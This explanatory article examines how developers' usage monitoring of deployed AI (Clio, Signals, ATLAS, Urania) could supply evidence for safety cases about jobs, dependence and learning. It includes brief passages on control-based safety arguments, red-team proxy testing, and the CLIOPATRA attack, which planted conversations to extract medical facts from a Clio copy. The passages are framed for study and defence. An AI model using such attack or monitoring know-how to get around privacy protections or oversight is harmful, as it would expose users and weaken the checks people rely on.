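# Usage monitoring of deployed AI as evidence about effects on society

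## Usage monitoring and safety cases

Usage monitoring is a developer's analysis of how people use its AI system after release. The developer samples conversations, sorts them by topic or purpose, and publishes totals, shares or patterns, but keeps the conversations private. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and Microsoft have all published such analyses. Economists read them to learn which occupations use AI. The companies' safety teams use the same data to find out what their tests missed.

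A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. Safety cases are familiar in nuclear power and aviation, and researchers have started to sketch them for AI, mostly with catastrophes in mind. But a developer may also want to claim that its assistant is not causing junior staff to lose their jobs, that its users are not growing dependent on it, or that people still check the work and decisions they hand over to it. Usage data are an obvious possible source of evidence for such claims.

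### What a developer can see after release

The basic record is the conversation, which includes what the user typed, what the model answered, and details such as the language, the time of day and the number of exchanges. A single conversation reveals almost nothing about society, but a million of them sorted by topic give a rough picture of what people want from the product. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced a tool that sorts conversations without showing them to human analysts, compared the result to Google Trends, a public service that charts what people search for without showing who searched.

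An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs, sometimes on a single instruction. The log of an agent session therefore contains much of what the system did but little of what the user thought about it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used its products, and it reported on sessions with its agent products, Claude Code and Cowork, alongside ordinary chat.

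Monitoring can also use account signals, such as the subscription plan, the country, or an age that the user has entered. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of figures on ChatGPT, sorts messages by self-reported age and, because OpenAI does not collect gender, by whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. Some patterns exist only across accounts. In September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The overall pattern broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did, and the company removed the accounts.

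Feedback, the least orderly of these sources, includes ratings, complaints and reports of flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies collect it inconsistently and seldom in a standard form. Developers can also survey users directly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users about their work and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. This let it compare people's expectations and worries with how they had used the product, although, as Anthropic acknowledged, the respondents do not represent the general population.

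Usage monitoring covers only what happens inside the product. If a user asks for a complete memo and receives one, the developer's record is the same whether the user sends it unread or spends an hour rewriting it. Anthropic (2025) gave a nearly identical example among the limits of its first study of AI at work. It added that it could not be sure whether a given task was for work, since someone who wants help with a piece of writing may be at the office or may be writing a novel at home. Users can also switch between AI products, so no single company sees all of a person's AI use. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people behind misuse may turn to different AI models at different points in their work.

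### Who publishes what

Developers turn this material into usage studies, economic indices and misuse reports. A usage study describes who uses a product and for what. An economic index matches work-related use to occupations and tasks, and developers repeat it at intervals so that readers can follow changes. A misuse report describes operations, such as fraud or spying, that the company has detected and stopped. It fits the definition of usage monitoring only loosely, because it uses selected cases rather than totals or shares. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states in its introduction that its cases are notable and novel, not typical.

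The misuse reports came first. OpenAI began its series in February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, followed by a collection in September 2026 that covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the process behind its reports. Staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is responsible where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, fix the safeguards and share what they learned.

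Broad studies of ordinary use followed at the end of that year. Anthropic announced Clio on 12 December 2024, with a first analysis of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. On 10 February 2025 it launched the Anthropic Economic Index, for which it used Clio to match roughly a million conversations to O*NET, a US government database of around 20,000 work tasks grouped by occupation. Anthropic released the dataset with the findings and promised to repeat the analysis, which it has done, revising the method each time. The January 2026 edition began to distinguish between work, personal use and coursework. The June 2026 edition replaced the earlier seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling.

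Microsoft published a study of conversations with its assistant, Copilot, in July 2025. OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT followed in September 2025 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming wrote it, and Tech Digest reported that they analysed 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) presented early evidence from Signals, the company's new programme of public data-sharing. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the third version of Signals for anyone to reuse. That version is dated 26 October 2026, and its data run to September 2026. The figures for individual users cover only the plans that people generally manage for themselves. They omit enterprise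 accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

Google introduced ATLAS (Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study) in July 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) built the first version on 15 million de-identified interactions from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the Gemini API for outside developers. They sorted the interactions by occupation and work task, as Anthropic does, and also by about 300 household activities.

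The first thing to check when comparing these publications is the unit each one counts. Anthropic's early studies count conversations, Signals counts messages, and ATLAS counts interactions. One long conversation may contain fifty messages, so a share of messages from one company and a share of conversations from another can differ even if their users behave identically. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, both require monitoring after release, but no common standard exists, and Ziosi and colleagues describe current practice as largely voluntary and fragmented.

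### What a safety case is

In a safety case for a passenger lift in an office building, for example, the claim is that the lift will not injure its passengers by running out of control, provided that it carries no more than eight people and a technician inspects it twice a year. The argument is that the steel ropes can hold many times the weight of a full car and that, if something goes wrong anyway, a separate brake clamps the car to its rails. The evidence consists of a load test on the ropes, a test of the brake and the inspection log.

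The claim, argument and evidence in a lift's safety case can each fail separately. If the technicians tested a different grade of rope from the one in the shaft, the argument is still sound but the evidence does not support it. If the argument considers only falls, it is flawed even when a trial shows that the brake stops every fall, because a nearly empty car is lighter than its counterweight and can run away upwards. If the owner moves the lift to a warehouse and loads it with pallets, the case no longer applies, even though every test result may still be correct.

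In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call that last condition the scope and list it as a separate component alongside objectives (the claim that has to hold), arguments and evidence. They also insist that a safety case is about an outcome. A developer that can show it followed the design rules or ran the best available tests must still explain why those facts show that the system is safe enough. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the explanation. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

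Safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean compliance with fixed design rules. Safety cases spread because a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s convinced many people that these rules did not make companies think about their systems as a whole. Some engineers say that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. Most practitioners consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

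For AI, the best-known catalogue of arguments comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. Their subject is catastrophe, which they define as large-scale devastation, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and a developer who uses their framework has to show that its probability over a set period stays below a threshold such as 0.1%. They sort the possible arguments into four families:

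- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards that are in place, such as monitoring or limits on its access.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do great harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

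Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more powerful. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Data from real use could provide such evidence. Whether types of argument designed for catastrophes can also support claims about jobs or dependence is a separate question.

### What tests before release measure

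A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model or product that the developer or an outside group runs before release. Most of these tests measure capability, for example whether a model has crossed a threshold at which it could give real help with a cyberattack. Developers also check whether users can get around the model's safeguards and whether it shows bias or other unwanted tendencies.

The standard procedure for an inability argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team lists ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier than the real thing, on the reasoning that a model that fails the easier task cannot manage the harder one. The testers give the model extra training on those tasks, so that failure reflects a lack of ability rather than practice. If the model still fails, the developer has some evidence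 of inability. Clymer and colleagues admit that the list is the weak point, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything that outsiders will try, especially once they combine the model with other software.

Capability testing is good evidence for some claims but much weaker evidence for claims about what happens to people. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability test measures what a model can do, not the risk that follows from it. Most tests also examine a model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants. A tester can establish that a model writes competent legal summaries, but not whether law firms will then hire fewer trainees, because that depends on factors outside the test, such as the firms, their clients and the price of the product.

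Testers must also know in advance what they are looking for. Before releasing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic ran a wide range of safety tests. It then supplemented them by using Clio to look for harms in real use that the tests might have missed.

Some effects cannot be found by testing the product alone. Lifts made tall buildings practical and so changed the shape of cities, which no test of ropes and brakes would have shown. Similarly, a manager who asks an AI assistant for a first draft instead of giving the job to a trainee has done nothing alarming, and the assistant may have done the job well. But if a great many managers in a profession do this every week, its members may find after some years that they have stopped training their successors. This is a societal-scale effect, a change in a population that arises from many uses together and not from any one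 output.

Usage monitoring at least provides relevant data, since a developer can count the drafts people produce with its system, but that count doesn't show the number of trainees. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish data on where and how people use AI from data on its impact. Company publications consist mainly of usage data, while claims about jobs or dependence are about impact. This leaves open what could support a safety claim about effects that appear only when millions of people use a system.

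## Stating a claim and choosing a test for it

The worry that "AI makes people dependent" is too vague to test because it leaves open which people, what kind of dependence, and what the comparison is. A safety case needs a claim that could turn out to be false, so a developer has to name a population, an outcome, a period, a comparison and a threshold.

### From a worry to a claim

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to universities and wants to claim that it doesn't make students dependent. Dependence could mean emotional reliance, which researchers have studied in a trial of chatbot use and loneliness, or it could mean that students can no longer do the work without help. The second is the obvious concern for a tutor, and an exam taken without AI measures it fairly directly. The population might be all undergraduates in courses that offer the tutor, including those who never open it. The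 period should be long enough for habits to form, such as a full term. The company might then claim that, after one term, undergraduates in courses that offer the tutor score no more than 0.05 standard deviations lower on exams taken without AI than undergraduates in the same courses without the tutor.

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and education researchers use it to compare results from different tests. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report on a trial in Sierra Leone, equates a gain of 0.258 standard deviations with a move from the 50th percentile of a group to the 60th. The 0.05 in the claim is only an example. The developer has to choose a number and defend it, preferably before seeing any results.

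Without a threshold, a developer can easily mistake a failure to detect harm for evidence that there is none. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found no statistically significant change in how engaged students were with their courses. Their best estimate for whole classes was a fall of 0.05 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a fall of 0.27 to a rise of 0.16. A developer could truthfully report that the trial detected no effect on engagement, but could not use it to support a claim that engagement fell by less than 0.1 standard deviations, because the data are compatible with a fall more than twice that size. After release, the developer can use the same threshold to decide when to reopen the claim.

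The claim that "AI is wiping out junior jobs" could be tested by checking whether accountancy firms' hiring of people under 25 falls by more than 5%, relative to similar firms that did not adopt the assistant, in the two years after they adopt it. But if the adopting firms win clients from their rivals, the rivals may be the ones that hire fewer trainees. The comparison would then make the assistant look harmless, or even good for hiring. Testing a claim about the whole profession therefore requires hiring figures from all firms, whether or not they use AI.

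For delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system with little or no review, the outcome to measure is hard to choose. The claim "People let AI decide for them" might become a test of whether, six months after a benefits office introduces AI-drafted decisions, its caseworkers catch a share of serious errors no more than two percentage points below the share caught by colleagues who check drafts written by people. To measure this, the office would have to plant some errors and count how many the caseworkers find. The time spent on each draft would be much easier to record, but it may be short because the reviewer is an expert or long because the reviewer took a break.

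The choice of population can also make a product look more effective. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of Khan Academy's AI tutor in Tennessee schools, found that students assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The implied gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14. Khan, the company's founder, chose 0.14 as the number to anchor on in his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Both figures are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to offer the programme needs the lower one, since some of its students will leave partway through. People assessing harms are often tempted to do the opposite and average over everybody, which can hide serious damage to a small group of heavy users.

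### From use to the population

A claim about AI's effect on society depends on a chain of cause and effect, and each link needs its own evidence. People use the system, the use changes something for them, and those changes add up to a shift in the population. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear power and other high-risk industries routinely model how harms develop through such chains, while the practice is still at an early stage for AI.

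Claims about use itself cover how many people use the system, how often and for what. The developer's logs are usually the best evidence for these claims, and sometimes the only evidence.

To show an effect on users, researchers also need to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. They cannot observe it, because a student cannot both have and not have a tutor in the same term, so they compare users with other people, who may differ in ways that matter. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, which a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The organisation that commissioned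 the study equated this with about three extra months of learning. But students who practise more may be keener on maths, and might have done better even without Goblins.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If a lottery decides who gets the tutor, the two groups should on average start out equally keen and alike in other ways. Li and colleagues combined a lottery with a before-and-after comparison, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that exam averages rise from 70 to 75 in classes with AI, and from 70 to 73 in classes without it. The estimated effect is two points, not five, because something else, such as an easier exam, probably raised both groups by three. A usage log doesn't allow this comparison, because it starts on the day a person first uses the product and contains nobody who doesn't use it.

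The average effect of an AI system on a population is the average effect on users plus the average effect on non-users, each weighted by that group's share of the population. Non-users are easy to forget. Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania led a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons and writing feedback. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported that these teachers' students felt less motivated to learn, and that those with weaker teachers also scored lower in their final exams. The developer's logs would include the teachers but not their students.

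Multiplying the effect found in a small trial by the number of users does not always give the effect on society. A job applicant who polishes a letter with AI gains an advantage over other applicants, but the advantage disappears once everyone does it. Measuring effects like this requires data on the whole population, such as employment records or national exam results, and a way to compare places or periods with more and less AI use.

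### Four ways to test the same claim

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed extending safety evaluation beyond the laboratory, using three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. It used misinformation as an example. A capability test can show whether a model tends to produce false statements, but researchers have to study people using the model to find out how those statements affect readers. Systemic evaluation covers effects that emerge only at scale. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, gives political polarisation and changes in trust in public media as examples of these effects.

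Developers have mostly tested their systems at the capability layer, although trials with human participants have become more common, especially in education. The usage data that companies now publish do not fit neatly into any of the three layers, because they record human interaction on a systemic scale but do not measure its effects.

The claim about university students and their exams shows how the available methods differ. Testing the model before release is the cheapest. A tester can put thousands of questions to the tutor, check its explanations, and see whether it gives away answers when pressed. This puts no students at risk, and the tester can repeat it with the next version. But the tests may examine a version of the product that students rarely use. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial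 of an AI study assistant at the University of Maryland. The assistant had a tutor mode, which guided students towards an answer, and a default mode, which simply gave it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only two instructors had the tutor mode switched on at the end of the term. The university would therefore have learned very little from a perfect test score for that mode.

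Trials with human participants can measure what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with ordinary generative AI and some without. When the students then took tests unaided, those who had had access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there a week later. Such trials can also compare designs before a developer chooses one. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it, while a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. A short trial cannot show how often students would turn to AI in their ordinary coursework, when they are unsupervised and have a deadline the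 next morning.

A staged release tests a product in conditions closer to ordinary life. The organisation gives the product to a randomly chosen group first, and the rest wait. Li and colleagues did this with 55 classes at 19 universities, with about 7,200 students. Instructors designed their own AI aids, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises, and a lottery decided who would introduce them at once and who would wait at least one term. Classes with the aids scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in supervised exams without AI, or 0.32 when the researchers analysed individual students.

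The lottery assigned whole classes, so the result includes students who ignored the aids. The comparison ended when every instructor in the waiting group introduced AI the next time they taught, so the trial provides little evidence about effects that take years to appear. Students in the waiting group could also use any chatbot they liked in the meantime, so the trial compared purpose-built aids with existing AI use rather than with no AI use.

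Usage monitoring covers the most people for the longest time, including people who use the product in ways nobody planned, and it can track changes in behaviour week by week. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that, in the Sierra Leone trial, the share of queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while the share seeking solutions fell from 25% to 10%. A developer could produce such figures for millions of students at little extra cost. To test the claim about exams, however, the developer would still lack exam results and a group of students without the tutor.

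### Can tests before release supply the evidence?

There are good reasons to think that tests before release can never supply evidence about effects on society, which would leave developers little choice but to release their products and monitor how people use them. One reason is that the mix of uses does not exist until people have the product. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, reports that staff had expected students to ask the assistant for practice quizzes and for comments on their work. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while practice and test preparation made up 11.3% and requests for feedback on the student's own work only 0.7%.

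People also adapt over months, as the students in Sierra Leone did, and the product may change at the same time. Google updated its model six weeks into that trial. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed its tutor during the second year to open by default. A test before release covers only the product as it was then, and users who have not yet learned what they can use it for. Effects that depend on scale are even harder to test. A trial with 2,000 students cannot show whether employers will stop trusting degrees once most graduates have studied with AI.

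The education trials measured effects on users within weeks or months, and they included a counterfactual, which usage logs lack. Maryland could have given the assistant to all of its roughly 40,000 students and monitored the logs, but its provost, Jennifer King Rice, commissioned the trial first. The trial was already a release for the classes that received the assistant, but it let the university test the assistant before releasing it more widely. It also gave the provost a reason to hesitate while it was still easy to hold back.

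The statement is therefore wrong as a general claim. A developer could run a trial before release to learn how its tutor affects learning over one term, so it would be mistaken to say later that it could not have known. Tests of a model alone still cannot show what it does to people, and no test before release can reproduce a labour market or a school system full of users.

### Three trials of AI tutors

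The trials in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland all gave students an AI system to help them learn, and they produced three different answers.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Struggling maths students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Period | Eight weeks | Two school years | One term |
| Comparison | Standard maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
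| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | The district's regular maths test | Final course grades |
| Students who used the AI | 69% for at least 12 hours | 96% at least once | About 15% at least once |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 within the same course; −0.29 overall |

Counting tutoring conversations would not have revealed this pattern. The tutor would have looked like a success in Tennessee, where nearly every student tried it. In Maryland, where most students ignored it, it would have looked unpopular but unlikely to harm grades.

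Sorting the conversations by content would have helped a little. Google found that students in Sierra Leone were trying to develop their understanding or skills in 91.4% of conversations by volume, and seeking direct answers in only 5.0%. The weekly figures for solution-seeking, 25% and 10%, are higher because they are based on queries, which is another reason to check the unit. In Maryland, requests leaned towards quick information. But Liu and colleagues put explanations and solutions in the same category, so the two sets of labels can't be compared. They also warn that their categories are not direct evidence that students were relying on the AI to think for them.

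In Tennessee, students' scores rose, but an analyst who saw only their messages to the tutor might have concluded that they were learning nothing. The median student sent no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low think the practice itself probably raised the scores, because the gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor would predict. Their trial had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor, so it supports the claim that the whole programme helped but cannot show whether the AI tutor did.

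The Sierra Leone result is more favourable, but it too comes from a package, in which teachers planned each lesson around the AI, students worked with it in pairs, and the class discussed the material afterwards. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the headline figure. Students who were already good at maths gained the most, and the weakest may have gained little or nothing despite the average gain. A developer that wants to make a claim about the weakest students has to test it separately.

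The Maryland figure is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen, a professor of education, argues that too few students used the assistant for such a large effect to be believable, and simple arithmetic supports him. If about 15% of students used it and only they were harmed, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all students would mean that each user lost about 1.9. That would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, yet about 40% of users had only one session. Either the estimate is too high, or most of the harm fell on students who never used the assistant.

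Rice favours the second explanation. In an interview with Maryland Today, she suggested that offering an official assistant may have given students the impression that AI was acceptable in general, and so led them to use other AI tools. If so, the harmful use took place in other companies' products, where the maker of the assistant could not see it. This is plausible, but the trial does not establish it. The loss across all courses is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the −0.37 figure is a reason for concern but remains uncertain.

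Li and colleagues, who found a gain across undergraduate and graduate classes, believe the difference arose because their instructors designed the AI aids for their own classes, but concede that their trial was too small to show which designs worked. The studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues used final grades, which can include homework, whereas Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams and dropped ten sets of class results because students might have used AI in the assessment. That exclusion was sensible, but they had not planned it in advance.

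The trial by Li and colleagues is the closest match for the claim that an AI tutor lowers unaided exam scores by no more than 0.05 standard deviations, although 25 of its 55 classes were for graduate students. Its interval for whole classes runs from a gain of 0.02 to a gain of 0.51, which excludes a loss larger than 0.05. A developer could cite the trial for science and business courses in which willing instructors build the tool themselves, but not for an assistant that a university adds to every course and leaves on its default setting.

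## Collecting conversations while protecting users

Usage logs lack a comparison group, but they cover far more people than any trial. They also contain much that users would not want published. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that about 10% included information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. To use such conversations as evidence, a developer has to turn them into counts and descriptions that are safe to release. Every step that protects users also removes detail, sometimes including detail needed to support a safety claim.

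### From a transcript to a cluster

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best documented tool that does this. In an invented example, Priya runs a small accountancy firm in Hereford. She tells Claude that a client, Dawson's Bakery, has to pay a penalty for a late tax return, and she asks for a letter explaining it. She mentions that her trainee, Tom, normally writes these letters. When the draft arrives, she asks for a gentler tone, copies the second version and leaves.

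Her conversation first has to enter the sample. Anthropic has sampled in two ways. One is to pick conversations at random, so a conversation with two replies is as likely to be included as one with a hundred. The other is to pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversation around each one, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. If heavy users tend to have long conversations, sampling by reply will make these users look more common, which matters when measuring dependence. Anthropic sampled by conversation for its general picture of usage in October 2024, and by reply when it compared languages.

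Claude then answers a set of questions about each sampled conversation, and Anthropic calls the answers facets. A simple program can supply some of them, such as the number of messages. A small, cheap model supplies the others, such as what the user asked for. It is instructed to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Priya's conversation, it might write that the user wanted a letter explaining a late tax penalty to a client. This summary omits the bakery and Hereford, as it should, but it also omits Tom, who was the only clue to how AI might be affecting a trainee's work.

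Next, an embedding model converts the sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so Priya's request is placed near one for an email about a tax bill even if the two share few words. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps it secret because people running networks of fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

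A larger model names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name fits only the summaries inside. Priya's cluster might become "Draft letters to clients about tax". Clio then builds a hierarchy by grouping similar clusters, asking Claude to propose broader categories, merging duplicates and assigning each cluster to the best match. The number of clusters shrinks by a constant ratio at each level, so 1,000 might become 100 and then 10. Priya's could sit under "Write professional correspondence" and, above that, "Assist with business communication".

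Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model rates the names and descriptions of the remaining clusters for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text identifies an individual, 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means it is entirely general. Priya's cluster would score 5. An analyst sees its name, a two-sentence description and its size, but none of her words. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle to repeating it.

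### How Anthropic checked Clio

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude, which wrote the examples, tended to avoid making them convincing. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

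These are good results for sorting by topic, but the artificial test was easier than real use. Claude wrote each test conversation around a single subject, and Anthropic supplied the 20 topics for the final sorting. In real use, about 10% of Claude chats span several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), yet Clio assigns each chat to only one cluster. The 2024 tests also covered only topics, so they do not show whether labels about a user's mood or Claude's behaviour are accurate.

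Anthropic measured how often identifying information remained at each stage of processing. It appeared in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. An automated rater made these judgments, and it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards could fail together. That seems more likely when closely related models write the summaries, name the clusters and check the result.

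Outsiders have since tested the published output. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic gave the resulting clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because its description echoed the project's own wording. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This should make such links harder but will hide more small clusters.

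### Fixed categories and a clean room

For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. An internal tool, Privacy Filter, first removed personal details. Models then labelled each message, for example as work or not work, or as one of 333 work activities. No researcher read the messages. The researchers also gave the models up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, since a request such as "10 more" means nothing by itself.

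A fixed list of categories makes it easy to compare one month with the next, as long as the classifier stays the same. Clusters are less suitable because two runs of Clio on the same data produce different ones, and Anthropic itself recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. But a fixed list cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to put on it, so a developer that wants to track known uses and discover new ones has to run both methods.

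The OpenAI team also wanted to know what its users did for a living. A vendor collected employment and education records from public sources for about 130,000 users and worked through a data clean room, a secure system in which two parties can analyse their combined data without seeing each other's records. A committee of six co-authors, and then the data partner, had to approve any query that used these records. The partner allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample contained 99 anaesthesiologists, they would appear under a broader heading such as "medical professionals" or not at all. The vendor deleted the employment data after the study.

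Google's ATLAS combines the two approaches by clustering conversations and then matching the clusters to official lists of occupations and household activities. Iscenko and colleagues removed personal details and replaced the internal identifiers with new ones that cannot be traced back. Their system summarised each conversation, discarded the full text, and then summarised the summaries in each cluster. It dropped every cluster with fewer than 10 unique users. OpenAI's minimum was 100, but the two minimums address different risks. OpenAI was linking people's use of ChatGPT to public facts about their careers, which ATLAS did not do.

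### The privacy objection

Minimum group sizes draw on an older idea, k-anonymity, which requires that each person in a published dataset look the same as at least k − 1 others. Data that meets this requirement can still reveal secrets. If ten people from one village all ask about bankruptcy, publishing them as a cluster of ten hides who asked which question, but their neighbours can learn that all ten have money troubles. Clio's privacy check is meant to remove such a cluster, but that depends on a model detecting the problem.

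In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered medical facts from up to 65% of a set of artificial patient conversations. Anthropic replies that a real attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's questions or when it would sample conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic considers this effort far out of proportion to the reward. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance, and that the Imperial College audit did not consider this. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a failed two-week attack as proof that the system is safe, though it does not show that Clio has exposed any real user.

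Some users may object even if nothing leaks, because they confided in a chatbot and did not expect the company to analyse what they wrote. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that people might find Clio invasive, but argued that the public needs to know how people use AI, and that the company should describe the tool openly and limit who can see the results. It also consulted civil society groups and made changes in response. The promise of anonymity does not extend to safety work. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff run a different version for this purpose, and that a small number of them can link its results to individual accounts.

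### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a developer publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google system for analysing chatbot conversations, use the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

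P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, no result can be more than about 4% more likely with Priya's conversation in the data than without it, since e^0.04 is about 1.04. This holds whatever else an attacker knows about her. With ε at 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee is very weak.

A developer can protect users by adding or subtracting a random number, typically about 1/ε in size, before publishing a count. If ε is 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10 conversations. That hardly matters for a cluster of 20,000, but it makes the count for a cluster of 12 almost meaningless.

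Urania adds noise to the cluster centres and sizes, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a prepared list for each conversation in a sample from the cluster. Priya's letter might contribute "tax", "client" and "letter". Urania adds noise to the keyword counts as well, and the model that writes the cluster's description receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. It never receives the conversation itself, whereas Clio relies on a model to leave out Dawson's Bakery.

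This loses a lot of detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations. As they tightened privacy by lowering the ε for clustering from 10 to 2, along with the ε for keywords, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%. AI judges still preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because common keywords produce concise descriptions. But when a judge scored the two kinds separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good.

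The loss of accuracy from protecting privacy matters less when samples are large and questions are broad. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about images. They kept the total ε for all their aggregate statistics at or below 0.04 and still reported on roughly 800 clusters. The clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations each, so a little noise does not matter much. They also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

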